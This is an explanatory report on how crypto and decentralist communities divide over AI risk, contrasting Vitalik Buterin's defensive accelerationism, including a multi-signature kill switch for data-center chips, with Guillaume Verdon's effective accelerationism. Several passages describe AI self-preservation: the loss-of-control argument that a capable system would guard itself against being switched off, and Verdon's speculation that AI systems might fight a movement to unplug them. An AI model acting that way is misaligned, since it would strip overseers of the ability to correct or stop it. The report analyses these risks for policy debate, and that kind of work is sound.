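# How crypto and decentralization communities divide over AI risk

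## Who disagrees, and about which dangers

People who build, fund and use cryptocurrencies tend to distrust central authority, and since about 2022 they have disagreed over what that distrust implies for artificial intelligence. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) want AI to advance as fast as possible and oppose oversight of it, largely because they think oversight would centralize power. Supporters of defensive accelerationism (d/acc) want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and would accept some limits on AI. The leading figure in d/acc is Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-Canadian programmer who co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks. One of his proposals is a switch in the chips of AI data centers that could stop most of the world's AI computing for a year or two. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether anyone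 could safely hold such a switch.

### Networks without an owner

A cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries in a ledger, a record of who has paid whom. A bank keeps its ledger on its own computers and can freeze an account or refuse a payment. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers that belong to different people in different countries. Each computer checks every new entry against the same published rules and discards entries that break them. No operator can rewrite the record alone, and if someone shuts down a hundred of the machines, the rest carry on. Buterin first described Ethereum in a 2013 white paper, and the network started in 2015. Its ledger holds programs as well as payments, so people can run a loan or an auction on it without a company in the middle.

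Buterin judges this independence by what he calls the "walkaway test". According to U.Today's *Buterin Says Ethereum Has to Be Usable and Decentralized*, an application passes if it keeps running after its original developers disappear. Most online services would fail, since their users depend on one company staying in business and treating them well.

This understandably appeals to people who have been hurt by decisions left to someone else's judgment. Buterin, half in jest, traces his own conversion to the day the makers of the game World of Warcraft weakened his character's favourite spell and he learned "what horrors centralized services can bring". U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin* (2026) reports his more serious reasons. He wants Ethereum to offer a refuge from government surveillance, technology monopolies and manipulation on social media. The news site Unchained quotes his objection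 to plans for saving the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

In this report, a decentralist is someone who believes that power over money, information or computing should be spread widely and not depend on trust in one authority. Not everyone in crypto is a decentralist. Many people come to trade, and Buterin writes of "zero-sum gambling applications" on rival networks. Many decentralists also own no cryptocurrency and work on open-source software or private messaging.

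Both AI camps claim a connection with this tradition. In Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) the programme is an extension of crypto's values, such as resistance to censorship, to other areas of technology. On the e/acc side, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, expressed excitement about "network states", communities that would write their rules in software and compete for members and money. (Both names are pseudonyms. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the company Extropic.)

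However, according to U.Today, Buterin concedes that Ethereum is the "wrong-shaped tool" for fixing the whole world, because enforcing change everywhere takes a degree of centralized power that contradicts what the network stands for. This leaves a gap in the tradition's answer to AI risk, since a dangerous AI system would be a problem for the whole world and most proposals for dealing with one involve enforcement.

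### Compute, oversight and verifiable limits

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that turns data into a model, and running the model is the much smaller calculation done each time someone asks it a question. Compute comes up constantly in arguments about control because it has a physical side. It depends on chips in data centers, which need land and electricity, and an inspector can count chips but not ideas for a better algorithm.

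AI oversight means any arrangement that lets someone other than the developer inspect the development or use of an AI system, attach conditions to it, or stop it. Examples include laws that require safety tests before release, courts that make developers pay for damage, and treaties between states. These arrangements differ greatly in how much power they give and to whom, which is one reason "for or against regulation" describes the dispute poorly.

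A verifiable limit is a restriction on AI development that outsiders can check is being followed without taking the developer's word for it. If a company promises never to use more than 10,000 chips to train a model, only its own engineers know whether it keeps the promise. If every large AI chip were listed in a register, and inspectors checked randomly chosen data centers against the list, outsiders could check at least how many chips the company has in each place. They would need further evidence to know what it does with them. Someone who judges software by the walkaway test would see the register as very different from the promise. *d/acc* mentions registration, checks on the location of hardware, and random inspection as possible parts of such a system.

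### Three dangers

Misuse is the danger that one person or a small group uses AI to do harm on a scale that once took a laboratory or an intelligence agency, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's computers. The AI system does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's aims. How bad this gets depends on the offence/defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. A tool that finds holes in software helps defenders if they get it first and have time to repair the holes, but otherwise it helps attackers.

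Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human wishes and cannot be stopped. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Buterin sets out the usual argument in his essay *My techno-optimism*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a machine can't reach its goal if someone has switched it off. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to gather resources and guard itself against interference, whatever goal its makers had in mind. Nobody knows how to give a system the goal of caring for people in a way that holds up in situations its makers never imagined. Buterin calls this argument a speculative hypothesis with many steps, but thinks it deserves some worry because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He also fears a milder version, in which people live comfortably but machines make every important decision.

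Concentration of power is the risk that one company, state or group uses AI to dominate everyone else. It can arise even when AI does exactly what it is told, because too few people control it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse an order or carry it out badly. Buterin observed in 2023 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that similar techniques would let a political elite of 500 control a whole country. If robots do the fighting, there will also be no officer who can refuse to fire.

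These dangers can make one another more likely. Buterin argues in *d/acc* that where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who makes himself their protector and never leaves. Misuse, or the fear of it, can therefore concentrate power. He also thinks that if a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, ends in disaster, militaries are the most likely to be responsible. On that view, already concentrated power makes loss of control more likely.

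The parties still weigh the dangers very differently. Campaigners for AI safety often put loss of control first. Effective accelerationists generally think that risk is negligible and fear the people who would be in charge of preventing it. Jezos and bayeslord add that their movement has no particular allegiance to biological life, so a future in which machines carry intelligence forward alarms them less than it does most people. Buterin takes all the dangers seriously, which makes his position harder to reduce to a slogan and opens him to criticism from both sides.

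### One licence, two readings

A law could require anyone who wants to train a model above a certain amount of compute to first get a licence from a government agency. The agency would ask for test results and could attach conditions or refuse.

For someone who fears losing control of AI, this provides a new way to stop its development. Few organizations can afford to train models that large, so the agency would know each of them. If tests showed a model evading its developers' instructions, an official could order the work to stop, even if the developers faced pressure from competitors and investors.

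Someone who fears concentration of power reads the same text and finds a government office choosing who may own the strongest technology of the age. Large companies have lawyers to fill in the forms, and a university group or a band of volunteers may not. Officials can trade approvals for favours. And the state is unlikely to turn itself down: as *d/acc* points out, safety rules by default exempt the military of the government that passes them, along with the companies that work closely with it. The law might then leave the most dangerous projects alone while it thins out their rivals. (A person chiefly worried about misuse may well shrug at the whole scheme, since a licence for training does nothing about a model that anyone can already download.)

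Both readers understand the law. They could agree on how many companies it covers and how competent the agency's staff are, and still vote on opposite sides. But the details of the law can change their votes. A ceiling that also binds the army, and that no official can waive, is harder to turn into a monopoly than a licence that an office grants case by case. Crypto developers value what they call credible neutrality, which a rule has if it visibly treats everyone alike and favours no named party.

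A little evidence suggests that this distinction matters to them. In November 2023 Buterin ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather have one party monopolize a technology too dangerous to release for anyone to use, or have everyone wait ten years for it. He varied who the monopolist would be, and respondents voted overwhelmingly for the delay every time, which surprised him. They were not a random sample of the crypto community or the wider public, and voting committed them to nothing. Still, the results suggest that some people who dislike central control object less to a limit on everyone than to one that exempts a single party.

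### Four cryptographic tools

Cryptography partly determines whether a limit can be both neutral and checkable, and the proposals rely on a few tools that crypto developers use every day.

A **digital signature** shows who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she publishes. Her computer calculates the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. If Alice signs "Alice pays Bob 5 coins" and Bob changes the 5 to 50, the check fails and the network discards the payment.

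A **k-of-n signature rule** allows an action only if at least k of n named parties provide valid signatures. A club might have five key-holders for its savings, any three of whom can release money. Ukraine DAO, a group that raised cryptocurrency for Ukraine, has a safe with several key-holders, including Buterin's father. A thief needs k keys to steal the money, while n − k + 1 key-holders can block a payment by refusing to sign, because fewer than k then remain. Under a three-of-five rule, both numbers are three. Under a three-of-three rule, theft still takes three keys, but a single refusal blocks everything. In *d/acc*, Buterin sketches a version of his chip switch with a three-of-three rule, in which data-center AI chips keep running only if three international bodies all sign every week.

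A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend has strong grounds to believe that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. Real systems do this with algebra, so a citizen could prove she is over 18 without showing her date of birth.

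An **attestation** is a signed statement by a secure chip about what hardware or software is running. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, in circuits meant to stop anyone from reading it. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the machine's software and signs it with that key. A bank can require an attestation from a customer's phone and block the phone if the fingerprint shows that someone has tampered with the operating system.

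Decentralists have more reason to be wary of attestation than of the other tools. Anyone can check a signature or a zero-knowledge proof with published mathematics, but relying on an attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer that installed the key and the hardware that protects it. A manufacturer that secretly kept copies of its keys could forge any statement, and so could a laboratory able to extract a key.

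### The dispute from 2022 to 2026

"Beff Jezos" announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022 (The New Atlantis, *Tech Strikes Back*), and he and bayeslord published their *Notes* that July. The movement got its best-known endorsement on 16 October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests heavily in crypto, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". Buterin replied on 27 November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*, which introduced d/acc, and on 5 January 2025 he added the proposal for a switch in AI chips. Buterin and Verdon debated on 25 March 2026 in a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), which its parent firm rebroadcast in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). On 8 November 2026, days after voters in ten American states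 had decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, Buterin said that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good" (quoted in Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*).

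## Why effective accelerationists reject AI oversight

The written case against AI oversight comes mainly from the *Notes* by Verdon and bayeslord, Andreessen's manifesto, and the interviews Verdon has given since he lost his anonymity in December 2023. It contains four arguments, about physics, competition, power and self-fulfilling fear. A person can accept any one of them and reject the rest, though supporters usually present them as a single worldview.

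The leading writers differ. Andreessen names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" and, like them, describes the market as a form of intelligence, but his case for growth is economic. He says growth comes from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He calls people "the ultimate resource", hopes for 50 billion of them, and insists that machines work for us. Jezos and bayeslord start from thermodynamics and expect intelligence to leave biological bodies behind as it spreads to the stars.

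### The physical argument

1. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more energy and gives it off as heat.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are all products of this tendency.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with more intelligence and more energy use.
4. People should serve this direction, so they should not slow AI down.

The first premise comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how lifelike behaviour can arise in ordinary matter. He calls the tendency dissipative adaptation. Dissipation is the turning of useful energy into heat, as when friction brings a billiard ball to rest. The laws of motion would also allow the reverse, in which the jiggling atoms of the cloth all happen to push the ball back towards the cue, but this is extraordinarily improbable. In 1999 the physicist G. E. Crooks worked out how improbable:

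P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy the process adds to its surroundings. For the ball, that is the energy it loses divided by the temperature of the table (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1). If the ball starts with one joule of energy in a room at 20 °C, ΔS is about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The odds against the shot playing backwards are e to that power, a number with roughly 10²⁰ digits.

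England extended this result to compare two states, B and C, that a system might reach from the same starting point. A state here is something an observer could measure, such as "a dish with 1,000 bacteria", which a vast number of arrangements of atoms would match. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a close reading of England's paper by a critic of e/acc, explains the result as a sum of four terms. B is likelier than C to the extent that B:

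- lies closer to thermal equilibrium;
- can more easily revert to the starting point;
- involves more dissipation, on average, along the way;
- involves a more consistent amount of dissipation across the possible routes.

Effective accelerationists rely on the third term, which concerns dissipation. If the other three terms are equal, the state that dissipates more energy is more likely to occur, so the same atoms might be more likely to form a colony of algae living on sunlight than a lifeless soup.

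The critic finds no mistake in England's derivation, but thinks it supports much less than e/acc infers from it. England assumes a system surrounded by a heat bath, with an outside source of useful energy. Earth qualifies because the Sun supplies energy and cold space absorbs heat. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so the result doesn't apply to it, and the third step of e/acc's argument fails.

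Even on Earth, dissipation doesn't single out life. A tree turns sunlight into sugar and later burns the sugar, so all of that energy ends up as heat, just as it does when sunlight hits bare soil. Lifeless Mercury receives and gives off about as much solar energy in total as Earth does. Whether life appears depends on chemistry, which enters England's equation through terms that nobody can calculate for a planet. If the aim were to produce entropy, the best use for a large stock of nutrients would be to drop it into a black hole, which produces more entropy than feeding it to any number of generations of bacteria.

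Even if the physics held, the last step of the argument would go from what the universe does to what people ought to do, which requires a premise about what is good. A reader made this point in a comment under the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. Also, if growth is a law like gravity, which people can't choose to disobey, nobody needs a movement to promote it, and if people can choose otherwise, they need a reason to choose growth.

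In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, Verdon said that nobody can stop progress, and that people can only decide not to cause unnecessary suffering on the way. He also said that physics offers objective quantities, such as the energy a civilization captures, whereas suffering is "not even an objective thing". These claims don't fit together well. In the same reply, he objected to the "suffering and oppression" he expects from people who want to restrain AI, but suffering can't be a reason to object if it is too vague to guide action.

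Verdon was more flexible in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, where he debated Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns for strict limits on the technology. According to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a review by a critic of e/acc, Verdon briefly admitted that he also values things other than energy and growth for their own sake. This is sensible, but it means he can no longer use the physical argument to reject oversight. If other things matter too, someone has to weigh them against growth, and a society might reasonably decide that a particular risk isn't worth taking.

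### The selection argument

Much of what e/acc wants from physics it could get from ordinary competition:

1. Societies improve faster when people try many different things.
2. Central control reduces the number of things people try.
3. Societies that improve slowly lose ground to those that improve quickly.
4. A society that restrains AI will therefore fade, however good its intentions.

To support the first premise, Jezos and bayeslord cite biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. For example, suppose half of an economy's output comes from firms that don't grow and half from firms that grow by 20% a year. Average growth in the first year is 10%. The fast firms then produce 60 of every 110 units, so average growth in the second year is 10.9%. If every firm had grown by 10%, there would have been no variation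 for selection to act on, and the average would have stayed at 10%.

Andreessen argues that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", and Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die". Hsu asked Verdon to imagine a world where one region slows AI down and another doesn't. Both men expected the second region to dominate and the first to become irrelevant. Verdon added that, in the longer term, a civilization that stood still might lack the technology to deflect an asteroid.

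A country that gave up a technology as useful as AI while its rivals kept it would probably lose wealth and military strength. But fitness in Fisher's sense means only success at multiplying. A strain of flu that spreads faster is fitter, and nobody thinks people should help it spread.

Selection also works only if there are survivors. Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would happily accept as much variety as possible if someone could reduce the chance of a terrible outcome for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He argued that breakthroughs come from the same extreme events as disasters, and that a society that suppresses these extremes becomes rigid and eventually breaks down.

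He is right that nobody can sort all experiments into good and bad in advance, but some sorting is possible. A country can forbid amateur work on smallpox and still have thousands of biotechnology companies. Leahy's objection was that a civilization that keeps rolling dice, with no plan to remove the bad faces or ever stop, eventually rolls the one that kills it. If each roll carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rolls and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. A failed company leaves its competitors to carry on, but no competitor would carry on after human extinction. (Nobody knows the real odds for AI, and Verdon would dispute that they are anywhere near 1% per step.)

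Even more awkwardly for the argument, if the better competitor always wins and machines become better competitors than people, then people lose. Speeding up AI would make humanity's replacement come sooner. Jezos and bayeslord answer part of this worry by claiming that "zombie" intelligences, which have no consciousness, would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones, but they give no evidence. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the best possible replicator might be a mindless machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

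Hsu put a version of this to Verdon on behalf of people who would refuse any future without humans, however impressive its machines. Verdon said he understood the attachment, since evolution selects for creatures that want to preserve their own kind. But he thinks humans who stay exactly as they are will die out anyway. He expects some people to alter their genes with AI's help, some to merge with machines through wearables or implants, and some wholly artificial minds to exist alongside them. He says he is at peace with all of these outcomes.

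He also gave reasons to expect humans and machines to coexist. Current AI systems, he said, have little or no interest in their own survival, since each one starts up, reads its notes, does some work and shuts down. Trade could also align the interests of humans and machines, as it already does for self-interested people. He conceded that machines might come to value their own persistence if their design changes, and elsewhere in the interview he described AI systems as already becoming more persistent. His reassurance therefore depends on a design choice that competition may reverse, because customers have uses for a system that remembers its work and keeps going. Trade, meanwhile, protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from buying than from taking. Someone who shares Verdon's lack of allegiance to biological life may find this acceptable, but for everyone else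 the selection argument is a reason to fear AI as well as to build it.

The argument shows that restraint by one country alone may be futile, but this is not a reason to reject restraint by all countries together. Verdon and Hsu therefore go on to ask who would have to enforce joint restraint.

### The capture argument

1. A limit on AI works only if nobody can escape it.
2. Enforcing such a limit takes a central authority with power over everyone who might build AI.
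3. Positions of great power attract people who want power for themselves.
4. Oversight would therefore end with a few companies and officials using AI to control everyone else, which is worse than the risk it was supposed to prevent.

In the Manifold interview, Hsu illustrated the first two steps with Singapore. If every other country stops building AI and Singapore doesn't, Singapore wins, so the limit would require something like a world government. Verdon agreed and said the authority would have to watch "every ounce of compute" and every person building a computer in a basement. He said it would merge with the leading laboratories and persuade the public that ordinary people are not responsible enough to have AI. Its own AI would predict how people think and could manufacture their consent to anything. Elections might continue but would mean nothing. Verdon said he would rather die than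 let this happen.

His third step applies even if the first people to hold power are good. Verdon said he thinks Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is a good person. But a good person can lose control of a company, and whoever takes it over inherits whatever it has built. Engineers would say such a system lacks fault tolerance, because corrupting one central part gives control of the whole. If there are many independent groups and one is captured, the others can still outgrow it. For the same reason, Verdon thinks the greatest danger in AI is a large gap in capability between one company or country and the rest, and he supports open-source models as an imperfect way to narrow it.

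Andreessen lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, among his movement's enemies, next to monopolies and cartels. He also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that a central planner can't gather the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Jezos and bayeslord add that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that officials steer a chaotic system with models simple enough for a person to understand. They think even total surveillance wouldn't fix this.

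Hayek's point is a good argument against letting officials decide which AI products people should have. It has less force against a simple prohibition. Governments banned leaded petrol because it poisoned people, without needing to forecast how the economy would adapt.

The first two premises describe a permanent, worldwide ban on building powerful AI, and most oversight falls far short of that. A court can make a company pay for the damage its model causes without a world government. A limit on the largest training runs would require policing basements only if someone could train a dangerous model in one. Verdon assumes that control has to be total to be useful. He is wrong if dangerous systems need tens of thousands of specialized chips, but he has a strong point if clever programmers can build them with a few hundred.

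Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. But Verdon told Hsu that Anthropic seems to be on the edge of creating a "singleton", a single AI system that dominates all others. By his account, the concentration of power he fears most is coming from a private company, before any world government exists to help it. He says Anthropic's ideology drives it to build something for which there is no market demand. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt that the market would stop such a company without oversight.

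Spreading AI widely also has risks. During their debate, Leahy asked Verdon whether someone should publish the blueprints of the F-16 fighter, and then whether they should publish an AI that could design one. The more people have a dangerous capability, the more safety depends on whether defending is easier than attacking. Verdon hopes that many roughly equal AI systems would have no incentive to fight on a large scale. That may hold for countries that can retaliate against each other, but it offers little protection against a small group that doesn't care about retaliation.

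Despite these weaknesses, the capture argument is the most persuasive of the four, and it doesn't depend on the thermodynamics or the indifference to biology. It should appeal especially to people who hold cryptocurrency, because it uses the same reasoning that usually leads them to prefer a blockchain to a bank. They also have something to lose, because an authority with power over every computer would have power over the machines that run their networks.

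The two movements overlap socially too. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian welcomes e/acc as a return to the interests of the extropians, an older circle of technological optimists whose mailing lists discussed crypto, mind uploading and space travel. E/acc also defines itself against effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who worry about AI. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, much of the public first heard of effective altruism through the rise and fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor in crypto. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 with its customers' money missing, which gave crypto holders who lost savings there a concrete reason to distrust people who asked for power in the name of altruism.

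### The argument that fear brings on disaster

1. People steer the world towards the future they expect.
2. Those who dwell on AI catastrophe explore dangerous designs and provoke conflict with machines.
3. Predictions of doom therefore make doom more likely, and people should stop making them.

Verdon calls this "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself come true. In the Manifold interview he compared AI with virology, where researchers who study the worst possible viruses may create one and let it escape. He claimed that Anthropic had trained a model specifically for offensive cybersecurity, and so caused its own recent trouble with the American government over its Fable and Mythos models. He also warned that if AI systems ever want to survive, a human movement to unplug them would give them a reason to fight.

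History gives him some support. People often build dangerous technology because they fear someone else will build it first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who worried about dangerous AI, and both now build the most powerful systems they can.

A prediction can also defeat itself, however. If a flood warning leads people to build a dam, the flood does no harm. A prediction's effect depends on how people respond, but Verdon's argument treats someone who responds to a warning by building the dangerous thing the same as someone who tries to stop others building it. His virus example even points towards more oversight. If curiosity about deadly viruses can cause a leak, the obvious remedy is to regulate who may experiment on them and in what kind of laboratory.

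Verdon doesn't apply the argument to his own warnings either. When Hsu asked him to describe the world he fears, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case it gave the other side ideas. Then he described it in detail, presumably because he thinks, like people who warn about AI catastrophe, that people are more likely to prevent a danger they see coming.

### How much oversight they would accept

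The founding texts, read literally, reject central control of almost anything. Jezos and bayeslord object to "over-regulating technologies" in general, and recommend letting the market find out how to use each new one. Andreessen lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology. He is especially scornful of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence it is safe, and blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power stations.

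Neither Andreessen nor Verdon argues for abolishing government. Andreessen wants strong national defence and sees no conflict between markets and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people. Verdon wants AI laboratories and the state to remain separate, which would require some kind of rule. He also relies on trade to align people with machines, and that trade needs courts to enforce its contracts.

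Verdon made the clearest concession in his debate with Leahy. After about a quarter of an hour near the start on whether any technology should be banned, he eventually allowed that some might deserve it. When Leahy later pressed for better policy and stronger institutions, Verdon replied that they were worth having but that it was far too early for them in AI. He therefore accepts in principle that a technology can be dangerous enough to restrict, and objects mainly to restrictions on building and releasing AI models and to imposing restrictions now.

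But a person who accepts limits later should be able to say what would trigger them. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the right time had come, and Verdon answered only that it hadn't. He could have named a sign, such as an AI system that copies itself to other computers without permission, or a cyberattack that no human team could carry out. Without such a sign, people who want to wait can keep saying it is "too early", which in practice works like saying "never".

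Critics disagree about how to interpret such concessions. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* finds that Verdon often made a reasonable claim, switched to a much stronger one, and then went back, and that his later Twitter posts showed little of the moderation he had shown in the debate. Followers who know the movement mainly through those posts may never have seen him accept a ban on anything. When Verdon debated Buterin in March 2026, he again faced an opponent who could ask him to choose between the moderate position and the stronger one.

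Verdon also has money at stake. He co-founded Extropic in 2022 to make AI chips whose circuits work with probabilities instead of fixed ones and zeros. The company announced $14.1 million in initial funding the following year. Some of its capital came from his earlier venture in NFTs, digital collectibles traded on blockchains. He told Hsu that he is "completely forking the tech tree" of silicon, and that AI can come much closer to the brain's energy efficiency within a decade. A long slowdown in AI could shrink the market for such chips before his company has established itself.

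Citation Needed goes further, calling both e/acc and effective altruism a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. That may explain why investors like the philosophy, but an argument can be sound even if it suits the person making it, and a crypto holder who has never heard of Extropic can still worry about capture. Verdon's interest matters more when listeners have to take his word, as with his claims about how Anthropic trained its models or how soon limits on AI might become necessary.

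## Why defensive accelerationists put protection first

Leahy's question to Verdon about the F-16 blueprints is awkward for anyone who wants to spread AI widely. Publishing a powerful tool is fairly safe if people can easily protect themselves against its misuse, but dangerous otherwise. Buterin built his programme around this problem. He wants to make protection easier first, so that many people can hold powerful technology without a few of them killing the rest.

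Vitalik Buterin has more in common with e/acc than his support for limits on AI might suggest. In *My techno-optimism* he complains that the American drug regulator is far too willing to delay new medicines, and that bioethicists worry more about 20 deaths in an experiment than about 200,000 deaths from a late treatment. But he doesn't trust that growth will go in a good direction by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after people concerned about the climate spent decades pushing engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He concludes that people can choose which technologies arrive sooner, and that they must, because the pursuit of profit won't lead to good choices.

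### Mountains and steppes

Buterin's argument for choosing defence starts with geography. Switzerland leaves large powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks it survived among stronger neighbours partly because mountains are hard to invade. Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, sheltered societies with hardly any government. The Eurasian steppe has few obstacles to cavalry, and he calls it the opposite of a political utopia. Islands do well because they are easy to trade with but hard to invade.

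Buterin infers that self-government depends on how easily people can defend themselves. A group that can protect itself easily doesn't need to obey a stronger one. Where attack is easy, people suffer until someone strong enough to stop the attackers takes charge, and then nobody can remove that ruler. Technology, like terrain, affects how easy defence is, but people can choose what technology to build. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, Buterin said the aim is to make the world more like mountains and rivers and less like the Mongolian steppe.

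An invented example shows how towns come to rely on a protector. Suppose 100 towns each have goods worth 100 coins, and raiding an undefended town costs 10 coins. Each coin a town spends on walls makes a raid r coins more expensive. Raids stop being profitable when they cost 100 coins, so the walls must add 90 coins to the cost of a raid, and each town must spend 90/r coins on them.

| Terrain | r | Cost of safe walls, per town |
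|---|---|---|
| Steppe | 0.5 | 180 coins |
| Hills | 5 | 18 coins |
| Mountains | 10 | 9 coins |

Now a warlord offers to guard all 100 towns with an army that costs 2,000 coins, or 20 per town. On the steppe, safe walls cost more than a town owns, so every town accepts. Once they depend on him, he can charge each of them almost 100 coins, since raiders would otherwise take everything. In the hills, a town can build its own walls for 18 coins, so it can turn him down even if he charges only the 20 coins his army costs. Walls and the army cost the same when r is 4.5. An invention that raises r from 4 to 5 saves each town only 4.5 coins, but it makes walls cheaper than the army, so the towns no longer need the warlord.

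Strong defences do not always protect freedom. Afghanistan is mountainous and has had many oppressive rulers. Castles were excellent defences, and the lords inside used them to dominate the villagers outside. Buterin is aware of this, and says in *d/acc* that he wants the kind of defence found in Switzerland or Zomia, not the kind feudal lords had. The walls in the example protect freedom only because a single town can afford them. If walls worked only at a size that took a rich man's money to build, better walls would put more people under the rule of lords.

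### Four fields of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four fields. Physical defence deals with large objects and biological defence with small ones. Cyber defence covers digital attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is, such as password theft. Information defence covers cases where they may disagree, such as a misleading post about an election.

In the physical field, Buterin thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure compared with missile shields, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Solar panels with batteries make a power supply more resilient. A saboteur can black out a region by hitting one large power station, but if 50,000 houses generate and store their own electricity, he has to hit most of them. Starlink, the satellite internet service that Buterin credits with helping to keep Ukraine connected,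 also protects people against cut cables. But one company runs Starlink and can switch it off, so it does better on defence than on decentralization.

Clean air is one of the simplest tools for biological defence. Someone with an airborne disease breathes out droplets that can float around a room for hours. The amount of virus in the air levels off at roughly the rate people breathe it out divided by the rate of removal. If ventilation changes the air in a room twice an hour, and filters clean another six roomfuls an hour, removal rises from two to eight and everyone inhales about a quarter as much virus. Filters work on viruses that nobody has identified yet, and don't require anyone to obey an order. *d/acc* includes a story set in 2042, in which heavy air filtering plays a large part in ending an outbreak. Sixty per cent of people also follow simple advice, such as wearing a mask when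 a pocket air tester beeps, and the disease is gone within two months.

Formal verification is a more demanding cyber defence tool. Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs and looks for wrong answers. But a function that takes one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need almost 600 years to test them all. With formal verification, a programmer writes down exactly what the code must do, and a program checks a mathematical proof that it does so for every input. An attacker then can't find an input that makes the code break those rules, but may still exploit something the programmer forgot to include in them.

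Buterin's favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, the system that lets users of Twitter (now X) attach corrections to posts. It favours notes that people across the political spectrum find helpful. Suppose 1,000 left-wing and 500 right-wing users rate two notes. The first is rated helpful by 95% of the left and 30% of the right, which gives it 1,100 votes. The second is rated helpful by 60% of each group, which gives it 900. A simple count would put the first note ahead, but Community Notes would rank the second higher. This makes it harder for the larger camp to use corrections against the smaller one, although a true note that one side hates may never appear.

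### The people building it

Defensive accelerationism has gained some institutions. In November 2024 Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, gave a full day to d/acc, with speakers on all four fields and on technology for the brain. In a ten-minute talk there, *The d/acc Vision*, Buterin (2024) was pleased that biologists and programmers seemed interested in each other's work. The introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview pointed listeners to def/acc, a programme for founders of defensive companies at the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. A "pop-up city" in the Alps, described in *Zuitzerland*, lists defensive accelerationism among its principles and brought 200 to 300 people to Interlaken for two months in 2025.

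It is less clear who pays for the defences themselves. Clean air in a station protects passengers who paid nothing for it. Buterin wants vaccines and security tools to be open source so that nobody has to trust a secret design, but anyone can copy an open design and undercut the inventor. He admits in *d/acc* that avoiding central points of control hinders many ordinary business models. Some open-source companies make money, he says, but other important projects will need continuing support from people who get no special return.

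### What goes wrong when one part is missing

*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) remarks that Buterin combines ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin wants technology to be defensive, decentralized and fast. *d/acc* discusses what happens to people who give up one of these.

Some people want AI in as many hands as possible and pay little attention to what it is for. A few of them call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Spreading AI widely may prevent one particular group from ruling everyone. But if weapons improve and defenses don't, conquest gets easier and another group can take over. It also does nothing for humanity as a whole if the AI systems end up with the power.

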